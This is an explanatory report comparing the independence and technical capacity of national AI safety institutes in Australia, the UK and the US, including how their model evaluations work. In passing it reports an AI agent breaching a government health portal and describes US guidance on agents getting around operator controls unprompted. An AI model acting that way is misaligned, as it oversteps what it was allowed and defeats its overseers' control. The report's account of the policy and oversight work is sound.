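# The independence and technical capacity of national AI safety institutes: Australia compared with the United Kingdom and the United States

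## What is an AI safety institute, and where did these three come from?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, studies the risks they pose and advises government on what to do about them. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Two years later, Australia announced its own.

All three institutes sit inside government departments that work under a minister and are responsible for a policy area such as industry or commerce. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute, now on its third name, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works within the National Institute of Standards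 and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. None of the three is an outside watchdog, so this comparison is between different positions inside government.

### What an institute does

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes call themselves "technical organisations" in their mission statement (2024), and say they help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. Day to day, they test models, work out how to test them, and advise government.

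AISI recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have between a dangerous skill appearing in a company's product and the same skill being free to download.

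Testing methods are new and easy to get wrong, so the institutes also research testing itself. One of NIST's technical reports argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. The US institute has written on its research blog about cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The UK institute makes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for outside researchers to use and build on. Australia has contributed to joint exercises with other countries, some on how models perform in different languages and some on whether agents leak data or create fraud and cyber risks.

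The UK institute's directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia's summary, De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that companies' use of AI to build the next generation of AI could sharply speed up progress as early as 2027, and that researchers lack reliable evidence that present safety measures would control stronger systems. The US institute also writes guidance for companies. In October 2026 it and two security agencies published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that all ten are voluntary.

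Unlike an AI safety institute, a regulator can compel a company to do something and punish it if it refuses. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The US institute works through voluntary agreements with developers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. An AI safety institute does something like the crash test, but only on the models it can access. If the result is alarming, it can tell the company, the government and the public, but it cannot order the company to withdraw the model.

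Australia may soon have both an AI safety institute and an AI safety regulator. On 10 November 2026, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed a separate regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, the regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with financial penalties that the government has not yet specified.

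### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The institutes focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Newer models overtake these within months, so an institute with access only to last year's models would miss most of what it was set up to find.

Pre-release access is therefore important. It is permission to test a model before the public can use it, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. An institute doesn't need this permission for an open-weight model. The US institute could assess GLM-5.2, for example, because the Chinese company Z.ai had released it for anyone to download. An institute can use the public version of a closed model like any other customer, but it needs the company's consent to test it before release or without safeguards.

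A test that the UK institute published on 1 December 2026 shows the usual steps. The first is to obtain the model. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The institute also tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' cyber safeguards were deliberately off, because if a model refuses to attack a network, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not whether the model could have carried out the attack.

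Next the evaluators choose a dangerous capability, here the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and build a task that measures it. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network. It then built harder ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. The network has three separate zones for accounts and permissions (corporate, management and research), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The builders planted no route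 through it, so they did not know in advance what a solution would look like.

Each model had tools and started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system with security-testing software. It was connected to the network but had no login for it, and its only objective was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password in the research zone. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, though these results leave out any runs that stopped early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 presumably describe one of the quicker runs.

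A score means little without a comparison, ideally with a human baseline, in which skilled people attempt the same task and the evaluators record how often they succeed and how long they take. The comparison reported for Zero Energy is with other models. It shows how fast the models are improving, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as describing "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". It can't show whether a good human team would have needed a day or a month. The institute also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is a more useful measure for many real threats.

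The last step is to report the results along with the reasons to doubt them, and the institute listed many. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. The builders had planted no route through it, but they had accidentally misconfigured a router, which let a model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

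The test may also have understated the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. His assessment seems fair. The test is good evidence that these models can get through a defended network on their own when nobody is responding to the attack, but weak evidence of how they would perform against active defenders.

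### From Bletchley Park to the Australian announcement

The institutes grew out of a series of international summits. The UK government held the first, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up its institute the same month. The institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the summit, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024, the US institute signed formal agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

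At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, which committed its signatories to advancing the science of AI safety. A companion statement of 21 May set out an intention to cooperate on that science. The international network began on 21 November 2024, when its founding members met in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its mission statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Including government offices allowed countries without an institute to join, such as Australia, which announced its institute a year later.

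In 2025 the UK and the US both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. On 14 February the UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it promised a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, though the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. The US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* dates this change to 3 June.

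On 25 November 2025, the Australian Government announced an AI Safety Institute, taking up the name that its UK and US forerunners had both dropped. The announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, gave the new body the job of evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. It also promised that the institute would be able to ensure AI companies comply with Australian law, which sounds more like a regulator's work. The institute's current goals are more modest on this point, giving it the role of supporting regulators and agencies in responding to risks and harms.

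About a week later the network dropped "safety" from its name too. The UK government announced on 9 December, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that after talks in San Diego the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The new name describes more exactly what the members have in common, because governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure it. The network has since met again in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation.

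The US institute took its third name after President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "Artificial Intelligence". By 16 October the centre was publishing as CAISSI. Scientists use "super intelligence" for AI that surpasses humans at every conceivable task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The name could therefore easily mislead a newcomer, because the centre still tests current commercial models. Its mandate did not change, at least on paper. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match, almost word for word, those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the previous name, with "SI" in place of "AI".

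### Influence and ability

How far to rely on one of these institutes depends on who can influence it and what it is able to test. A minister, an official or an AI company might be able to steer its testing, delay its findings or keep them from the public. What it can test depends on its staff, computing power, tools, security clearances and access to models.

A lack of independence and a lack of technical capacity need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because either can make an institute look weak from outside. Zero Energy required a company willing to let the institute test its model without safeguards, specialists who could build a convincing network, and a security agency to check the design. An act of parliament protecting the institute's head from dismissal would have supplied none of these. But all that skill would not have helped the public much if someone in government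 had been able to withhold the report.

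## What does it mean for an institute to be separate from a department?

A public body is separate from a department to the extent that it controls its own leadership, money, staff and findings. It can have much more control over some of these than others. For example, a regulator may decide every case independently while borrowing all its staff from the department it sits in.

### Five legal forms

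Australia's main guide for officials who want to set up a new government body is the Department of Finance's *Types of Australian Government Bodies*. The UK's is the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, which dates from 2016. The two guides classify bodies differently, but five forms cover most of the range.

A branch or directorate, like the Australian institute, is part of a department. It may have its own name and logo, but its staff work for the department and its spending appears in the department's accounts, according to the Department of Finance's *Australian Government Organisations Register*. A minister can create one without going to parliament. The nearest equivalent in the UK handbook is an "office or taskforce", which usually lasts less than three years. Ministers control it far more directly than they control an arm's-length body.

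An executive agency has its own chief executive and targets but is legally part of its department. The UK government's guidance page *Public bodies* gives the Met Office, the national weather service, as an example. The minister sets the agency's policy and answers to parliament for it. This form separates running a service from making policy, so an agency has more freedom over management than over what it tells the public.

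A statutory office holder is a person who has particular functions under an act of parliament. The office holder can work inside a department and still make decisions independently. The Department of Finance points out that working inside a department saves money, because the department already has a chief financial officer and a human resources section.

A statutory authority is an organisation created by an act, usually with its own staff and budget. The nearest UK form is the non-departmental public body, such as the Health and Safety Executive. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says these bodies are more independent of ministers than executive agencies are. Non-departmental public bodies get most of their money as grant in aid, a regular payment from the department, which they can spend as they choose within broad limits.

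An outside body might be a charity, company or university institute that does work for government under a grant or contract. The Department of Finance gives the Australian Housing and Urban Research Institute as an example. Ministers have the least control over outside bodies, but they may also have the least right to information about them. They have no power to demand information from some incorporated associations that the Australian Government helps to form.

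| Form | Who appoints and removes the head? | Who employs the staff? | Who sets the budget? | Who approves publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch or directorate | Minister or senior officials, under ordinary public service rules | The department | The department | The department, often after consulting the minister |
| Executive agency | Minister appoints, through civil service recruitment; civil service rules govern removal | The civil service, with the agency managing them | The department | Usually the chief executive, within the department's policy |
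| Statutory office holder | Minister or head of state's representative; the act may limit the grounds for removal | Usually the host department | Usually the host department | The office holder, for functions the act protects |
| Statutory authority | Usually the minister or a board; the act may limit the grounds for removal | The authority | Government and parliament | The authority, if the act says so |
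| Outside body | Its own board or members | The body itself | Its funders and customers | The body itself, subject to its contracts |

The last column of the table, on who approves a report, is the least certain. The Cabinet Office compares public bodies on seven characteristics, including who prepares the accounts, but not on who approves reports. In a branch, approval follows the ordinary chain of command, while in a statutory body it depends on the wording of the act.

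An act of parliament also protects a body's existence. A branch of a department can disappear in a reorganisation, but the Department of Finance notes that an Australian statutory body legally exists until parliament repeals the law that established it, even if the government has already decided to abolish it.

A body's legal form alone does not show how independent it is. Some Australian bodies are corporations that can own property and sign contracts in their own name. Others are legally part of the Commonwealth, but these can still have strong protection from ministers. Governments also choose legal forms for reasons that have little to do with independence. The Parliament of Australia's *Organisational structures of Commonwealth entities* lists "the policy and political demands of the day" among them.

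### Three Australian examples

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates accidents and near-misses involving aircraft, ships and trains. Like an AI safety institute, it is not a regulator. It is legally part of the Commonwealth, but its governing act protects its independence unusually well.

The 2016 version of the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003* bars anyone from directing the Australian Transport Safety Bureau on how to carry out an investigation or what to put in a report. The minister can order the bureau to investigate something but cannot order it to stop. The bureau must publish a report as soon as practicable after finishing an investigation. If it abandons one, it must publish its reasons within 28 days. It can also compel people to answer questions and hand over evidence.

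The minister appoints the chief commissioner for up to five years. The minister can remove them only on listed grounds, such as misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy, undisclosed interests or long absence, and so cannot dismiss them over an embarrassing report. The bureau's staff are public servants, but they work for a separate agency that the chief commissioner heads.

The minister cannot edit the bureau's reports, but she still has some influence. The chief commissioner's term is renewable, and in August 2026 the minister, Catherine King, announced a second five-year term for Angus Mitchell, as DCN's *Angus gets another five years at the ATSB* (2026) reported. She can also give the bureau her views on its strategic direction, which it must take into account. In her latest statement of those views, which took effect in September 2025 and is on the ATSB's website, she asks for quarterly progress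 reports. The bureau depends on the government for money, and she also asks it to keep working with her department on options for its "long term financial sustainability".

The Gene Technology Regulator, who licenses work with genetically modified organisms, is a statutory office holder appointed by the Governor-General under the Gene Technology Act 2000. The health department supplies the regulator's staff, and its Office of the Gene Technology Regulator provides administrative support. The regulator's strongest protection is that the Act prevents anyone from directing the regulator on whether to grant a particular licence. An AI safety institute makes few decisions of that kind, so the same clause would do little for it unless parliament rewrote it to cover test results and reports.

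The eSafety Commissioner, who handles online harms under the Online Safety Act 2021, is also a statutory office holder appointed by the minister. Her office has drawn its staff from the Australian Communications and Media Authority, a statutory regulator, so she has access to an established organisation without depending on a minister's department for staff.

### Does legal protection work in practice?

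A body's formal independence is the set of protections written into law or its founding document. Its actual independence is how far it chooses its work and publishes its findings without approval or fear of reprisal. For more than twenty years, political scientists have studied how closely the two match, mostly in regulators.

Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known measure of formal independence in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002). His index has 21 indicators in five groups: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over money and organisation, and its powers. He read the legal rules for each agency, scored every indicator between 0 and 1 and averaged the results. A long term that cannot be renewed scores higher than a short renewable one, because its holder has no reason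 to please whoever decides on reappointment. The ATSB's chief commissioner would score below the maximum on this point.

An index of this kind makes it easy to compare agencies in different countries, but it doesn't measure informal influence, such as a minister's frequent phone calls to a regulator. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti studied such influence at 16 regulators in western Europe, using survey evidence on topics including contacts with politicians and companies, outside influence over budgets, and movement of staff between regulators and industry. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The age of an agency, the number of political actors able to block a change in policy, and membership of European networks of regulators also mattered.

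More encouragingly, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. They measured independence by whether agency heads left soon after a change of government, since those who did may have been pushed out.

These findings are compatible, because legal protection can improve an agency's chances of acting independently without guaranteeing that it will. The two studies also used different measures. Turnover reveals pressure that ends in a departure, but it misses a head who keeps the job by giving way. Surveys can detect quieter influence, but they depend on people answering candidly. Legal protection seems to help, but an agency's statute is not proof of how it behaves.

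Koen Verhoest, Guy Peters and colleagues explain part of the mismatch in *The Study of Organisational Autonomy* (2004), a conceptual review that doesn't score agencies. They distinguish a body's control over management, such as hiring, from its control over policy, meaning what it does and how. They also ask how far others can constrain the body through its structure, finances, legal status, and reporting or sanctions. A body may be free to choose its staff but have no say over what they work on.

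Reputation can also protect a body that has little legal protection. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) compares three US government departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won considerable freedom to start and shape programmes, while those in the Interior Department did not. Carpenter argues that the successful officials had built a reputation for competence and gained support from groups that politicians could not easily ignore. All three were ordinary departments, so legal separation can't explain the difference. This is encouraging for an AI safety institute inside a department, but a new institute has no reputation and would need years to build one.

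The evidence from Australia is thinner. *The Purpose of Small Statutory Agencies* (2024), a study by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), relied largely on interviews with leaders of ten such agencies in three jurisdictions. It concluded that independence is a matter of degree and that agencies negotiate it in practice. It also found that a small budget did not seriously threaten an agency's independence of purpose but affected which activities it could carry out. Agency leaders have some interest in describing themselves as independent, so the interviews are better evidence of how agencies negotiate independence than of how much they obtain.

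### Independence from whom?

Most of this research is about elected politicians. Freedom from ministers matters to an AI safety institute because a minister may want to avoid bad news before an election or a summit. The UK government accepts this kind of argument in principle. In *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, the Cabinet Office requires a proposed new body to pass at least one of three tests: it needs outside technical expertise, it needs political impartiality, or it needs independence from ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity". There is a good case that testing frontier models passes the first and third.

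A department can also influence an institute without any minister getting involved. An industry department has a duty to attract investment and help companies grow, so its officials will reasonably see a damaging report about an important investor as a problem. Replacing the minister would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the department's job.

Nuclear regulators have the longest experience of this kind of separation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan's nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan replaced the agency with a new authority attached to the environment ministry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now requires governments to make sure that their nuclear regulator is "effectively independent" in its safety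 decisions. Its *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) also asks for functional separation from organisations whose interests could unduly influence those decisions.

Under the IAEA's standard, a regulator is "effectively" independent only if it has enough competent staff and money to make its own judgements. A legally separate body that must rely entirely on what the operator tells it does not qualify. On this view, independence depends partly on technical capacity. The standard applies to regulators of hazardous facilities, so it doesn't bind an AI institute that only tests and advises, but the conflict between promoting an industry and reporting on its dangers is the same.

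An institute could be entirely independent of ministers and still depend on AI companies for access to models, computing power or future jobs for its staff. The need for expertise makes ties to industry hard to avoid. The ATSB, for example, needs people with long experience of transport, and its minister acknowledges that this can create conflicts of interest. She expects the bureau to manage them and publish its guidelines for doing so. Moving a body further from government can increase its dependence on industry if companies replace government as its source of money.

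### Six things to check

The legal forms and the research suggest six questions for comparing AI safety institutes. For each question, both the written rule and the usual practice matter.

1. Head: who chooses the institute's head, how long is the term, and on what grounds can someone end it early?
2. Budget: who decides how much money the institute gets, for how many years, and can anyone take it back during the year?
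3. Staff: does the institute hire its own people and set their pay, or does a department assign them?
4. Choice of work: who decides which models and dangers the institute tests, and can anyone stop a test?
5. Publication: who approves a report, is there a deadline, and must the institute explain a decision not to publish?
6. Power to obtain access: can the institute require a company to provide a model and information about it, or must it ask?

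A total score would hide serious weaknesses. An institute could do well on five of these questions but still need a minister's permission to publish, and good staffing would not make up for that. The ATSB does well on choice of work, publication and access, reasonably well on its head and staff, and less well on its budget.

### A hypothetical draft report

Suppose an institute's testers find that a new AI model, already on sale, will give an untrained person enough help to disable a city's water-treatment plant. In three weeks, the model's maker is due to announce a large data-centre investment with the industry minister on stage.

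In a branch of the industry department, the testers give their draft to the head of the branch, who sends it up through the department's senior officials. Any of them can ask for more checks or a softer summary. The team negotiating the company's investment may also see the draft, and so will the minister's office if officials follow their usual practice of warning it about sensitive news. The company probably has a copy too, so that it can correct errors in the draft and fix the fault. If it dislikes the findings, it can bypass the testers and complain to more senior officials who want its investment.

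The report can miss the announcement even if nobody orders a cover-up, because a few reasonable requests, one after another, can use up three weeks. The result might be wrong, the report might teach attackers how to repeat it, and the company needs time to repair the model. Unless the institute has a published rule on timing, outsiders cannot tell caution from pressure, and they may never learn that a draft existed.

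If the same testers worked in a statutory authority with an act modelled on the ATSB's, the authority could still show the draft to the company in confidence and consider its comments. It could also show the draft to the minister, who could argue against publication but couldn't order a change. The head of the authority would make the decision, and the minister couldn't dismiss them for it. The authority would have to publish once the work was complete, and could publish earlier if safety required it. If it dropped the investigation, it would have to explain why in public.

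There are still ways to delay the report. The authority decides when its work is complete, and a head who hopes for a second term may find a reason to wait. The government can cut the authority's next budget. If the authority relies on the company's goodwill for access, the company can threaten to withhold its next model. A power to demand access would weaken that threat.

Under a statutory office holder, the outcome would depend on what the act protected and who employed the testers. If the act protected the office holder's reports, the minister could not rewrite this report. But testers on loan from the industry department would know that their next job might be there, perhaps under the officials whose announcement they had spoiled.

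Much of the difference between a statutory authority and a branch of a department comes from the duty to publish. Without that duty, a statutory authority could withhold a report as quietly as a department could. A branch could have its own rule requiring publication within, say, 60 days of finishing a test. This would expose many delays, but the department could change the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

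### What separation costs

Creating a separate body takes time. In Australia, officials must first show that no existing body could do the work, according to the Department of Finance's *Further information on the key requirements of the Governance Policy*. For a new statutory body, they must then analyse at least three possible structures, get approval from the Cabinet or the prime minister, and set a date within ten years to end or review the body. Parliament must also pass an act. The UK government treats a new arm's-length body as a last resort, and *Cabinet Office updates guidance on quango creation ahead of Brexit* (Dunton, 2018) counted 12 stages in its approval process. AI companies may release several generations of models before such a process ends.

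A separate agency also has higher running costs, because it needs its own accounts, payroll, legal advice and information security, which a branch can share with the rest of its department. These costs are hardest on a small body, because money spent on administrators can't be spent on testers. The Cabinet Office's guidance also requires departments to put new bodies at least 60 miles from central London unless they obtain an exemption. An AI institute would presumably want an exemption if it were competing with London companies for engineers.

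Being separate from a department can also make it harder for a body to inform government decisions. Staff in a departmental branch may learn early that the government is drafting a law or preparing for a summit, and can offer evidence while it is still useful, whereas an outside body may find out only when the public does. The ATSB's minister tries to reduce this problem by asking the bureau to work closely with her department and send regular updates. Each of these links gives the department another opportunity to influence the bureau, although the act protects the content of the bureau's reports from that influence.

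A separate institute may also have less access to intelligence. To judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, testers may need secret information about what attackers can already do. A statutory body can hold security clearances and secure premises, but it has to arrange them and persuade the intelligence agencies to share. An institute inside a department that already handles secrets starts with an advantage, though an industry department may have fewer links to those agencies than a defence or home affairs department. An agency that supplies classified information will normally expect a say in what the institute publishes from it, whatever the institute's legal form.

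## How is the Australian institute set up, and what may it do?

The Australian institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It was not established by an act of parliament and has no power to compel a company to do anything. The fullest account of its design comes from two briefings that the department wrote for its ministers and later released under freedom of information law. The first, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), is dated 24 November 2025, the day before the government announced the institute. The second is an update from February 2026. The department blacked out parts of both, citing exemptions for Cabinet material, internal deliberations and national security. It withheld everything under the progress heading in the February briefing, so the two documents are much better evidence of what the department planned than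 of what it had built.

### From binding rules to an advisory branch

The government had earlier planned something stronger. In early 2024 it set up a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on mandatory guardrails, which would have been binding rules for AI in high-risk settings. It also planned a permanent body to bring in independent advice from civil society, industry and universities. In January 2025 Ed Husic, then industry minister, said the government was in the final stages of developing the guardrails.

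His successor, Tim Ayres, took a different approach. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, he described an institute "in the heart of government here in Canberra, working in my department". When the presenter raised Husic's promise, Ayres said he was building on that work but didn't explain what had happened to the rules. According to Startup Daily, the department told a senator that "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed" and that it would rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultations and the new institute instead.

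Public servants therefore took on some of the work that the government had intended for outsiders. The institute's staff are much less free to criticise the government in public than a professor on an advisory panel, who can do so and still return to teaching.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December 2025. Australia's ABC News (2026) later explained that the government had moved away from a single AI act and a central AI regulator, and would leave existing regulators to deal with AI harms in their own areas. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, defended this choice in his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*. He argued that the regulators for medicines, workplaces, consumer law and online safety already understand their sectors and can apply rules faster than a new body could.

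An advisory institute makes sense under this plan because other agencies hold the legal powers and need someone to tell them what the latest models can do. The plan is weaker against a danger that is not specific to any sector, such as a model's general skill at breaking into computer networks.

This also made it hard for the government to keep the promise it made when announcing the institute, that the institute would be able to ensure AI companies comply with the law. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* noted at the time that the government had given no detail of what this would involve. Three months later the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body", has no statutory powers and would not offer a public advisory service. A hospital unsure about a new AI product, for example, can't ask the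 institute for a ruling.

The prime minister's department has had its own Office of AI since July 2026, so some of the government's AI advisers are closer to the prime minister than the institute is.

### The chain above the branch

The institute belongs to the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Its head is a general manager in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of managers in the Australian public service. The position is at Band 1, the lowest of the Senior Executive Service's three bands, and people at this rank usually run a single branch. The general manager reports to the minister through the head of the division, a deputy secretary and then the secretary, who is the department's most senior official.

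The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026), the transcript of a budget hearing on 2 June 2026, lists acting officials in these posts: Jessica Foote as head of the division, Simon Writer as deputy secretary for science and technology, and Julia Pickworth as secretary. The list has separate entries for the Australian Space Agency and the National AI Centre, but none for the AI Safety Institute.

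Writer, who had previously headed the division, cleared both released briefings before they went to the ministers. Such clearance is not unusual, but it shows that a general manager may not make the final decision on what the branch tells a minister, let alone the public.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' job advertisement, *General Manager AI Safety Institute SES Band 1*, states that the institute is not a regulator or a statutory body, and that the general manager's post is not a statutory one. No act therefore fixes the general manager's term or limits the grounds for moving them to another job. The advertisement asks for someone who can "balance policy, technical and external pressures". One of the listed duties is to help carry out the National AI Plan so that Australia becomes a global leader in developing and adopting AI. The general manager is therefore formally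 responsible both for finding out what is wrong with AI models and for helping the department get more people to use them.

Outsiders also find it harder to see what a minister wants from a branch than from a separate body. At the June hearing, Pickworth said the government issues a statement of expectations to the National Reconstruction Fund Corporation, a body in the same portfolio that invests public money in industry. The corporation then has three months to reply with a statement of how it will meet them. A minister can direct a branch without this exchange. Ayres could mark the November briefing "Noted" or "Please discuss", and a minister who chooses "Please discuss" can redirect a branch's work in a conversation that leaves no public record.

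### Three objectives and four teams

The February briefing gives the institute three objectives: to help the government understand new developments in AI, to support agencies and regulators in responding to risks and harms, and to shape how people develop, use and govern advanced AI "in line with Australia's interests".

The National AI Plan distinguishes upstream risks from downstream harms. Upstream risks come from a model's capabilities and from how its developer built and trained it. Downstream harms are the effects on people once the model is in use. The institute covers both, so its remit ranges from hacking by AI agents to unfair decisions about welfare payments.

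It has four teams to do this. How they divide the work is easiest to see from the way they would handle a single problem, such as a new model that is unusually good at helping people forge identity documents.

The Emerging AI Risks team tracks new models and reports of harm, so it would probably notice the problem first. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team, the only one of the four teams whose main job is hands-on testing, would then test the model to find out how much help it gives and under what conditions its safeguards fail.

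The AI Risk Advisory team would turn the results into advice for the agencies that check people's identities. It also handles relations with outside experts and the intelligence agencies, which might know whether criminals were already using the model. The AI Regulatory Engagement team would manage requests from regulators and record what each one did about the problem.

This last task gives the institute modest influence, because it can notice when a regulator has done nothing. According to the briefing, the institute should "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked". But it can't make the regulator act, and the briefing doesn't provide for it to report the failure publicly.

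The institute's remit is broad, so its choice of work matters. Some experts want it to concentrate on frontier models and the catastrophes they might cause, while others would start with the scams, discrimination and privacy breaches that already affect Australians. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the institute would have to choose carefully because it has so little money. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the institute's head intends to work on both, and also to pay attention to harms to the most vulnerable people.

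### How findings reach the public

Most businesses will hear from the institute indirectly, through the National AI Centre, a separate part of the same department. The February briefing describes the centre as "the primary channel" for passing the institute's insights to industry and the public. The centre's job is to help organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The department chose it because it already had the networks and communication platforms that a small new branch would have had to build.

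The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page says that the centre "translates" the institute's insights into practical guidance. Such guidance can help a shop owner who is choosing a chatbot decide which settings to change, but it can't replace a published finding. It normally leaves out details a researcher needs to decide whether to believe a test, such as which version of the model the testers used, how many times they ran the test and what went wrong.

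The centre's interest in adoption is a bigger concern. Charlton argues that safety and adoption are partners, because Australians won't use technology they don't trust. He will often be right. If the institute finds that a product leaks customer data unless the user changes a setting, publishing this protects customers and makes the product more useful. But the two aims conflict when the institute finds that businesses should stop using a popular product. An organisation that exists to encourage adoption has a reason to soften that message or to delay it until the company has a fix. There is no evidence that the centre has ever done this, but the released papers contain no rule that would prevent it.

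The institute can also publish its own work. *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, from techpartner.news, reports that the government's original announcement promised research "to inform industry, academia and the Australian people". The institute's website has a publications section, where it could put full technical reports and leave the plain-language versions to the centre. This would remove much of the difficulty.

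If someone in the department held a report back, outsiders would have two main ways to find out. They could make a freedom of information request, although the exemptions the department used for its own briefings might also cover a draft evaluation. Or a senator could ask about it at an estimates hearing, where senators question ministers and officials about public spending. The Senate's position is that nobody may withhold details about the use of public funds unless parliament has expressly allowed it, but ministers do sometimes refuse, arguing that an answer would harm the public interest. Senators also may not ask officials for opinions on policy, so the head of the institute could tell them what a test found but would not have to say whether the government should restrict the model.

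### Kate Conroy and the Senate's questions

The institute's first head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who started in May 2026. ABC News first made her appointment public, citing two unnamed sources. A department spokesperson then confirmed that she was "general manager, AI governance" and that her team was working to establish the institute.

Conroy had mostly worked on the responsible use of AI in government and the armed forces. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems and then helped the Queensland government write rules for managing AI risks. She also co-wrote a framework for governments' use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. She still leads the air force's work on responsible AI, which might become a conflict of interest if the institute had to assess a system the air force was using.

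ABC News observed that the job had gone to an ethics specialist rather than a conventional technical specialist or a former regulator. However, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's speaker biography, *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, records that she specialised as a student in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, which is directly relevant to judging how much a test result can prove. The department also advertised separately for a head of AI safety research and testing.

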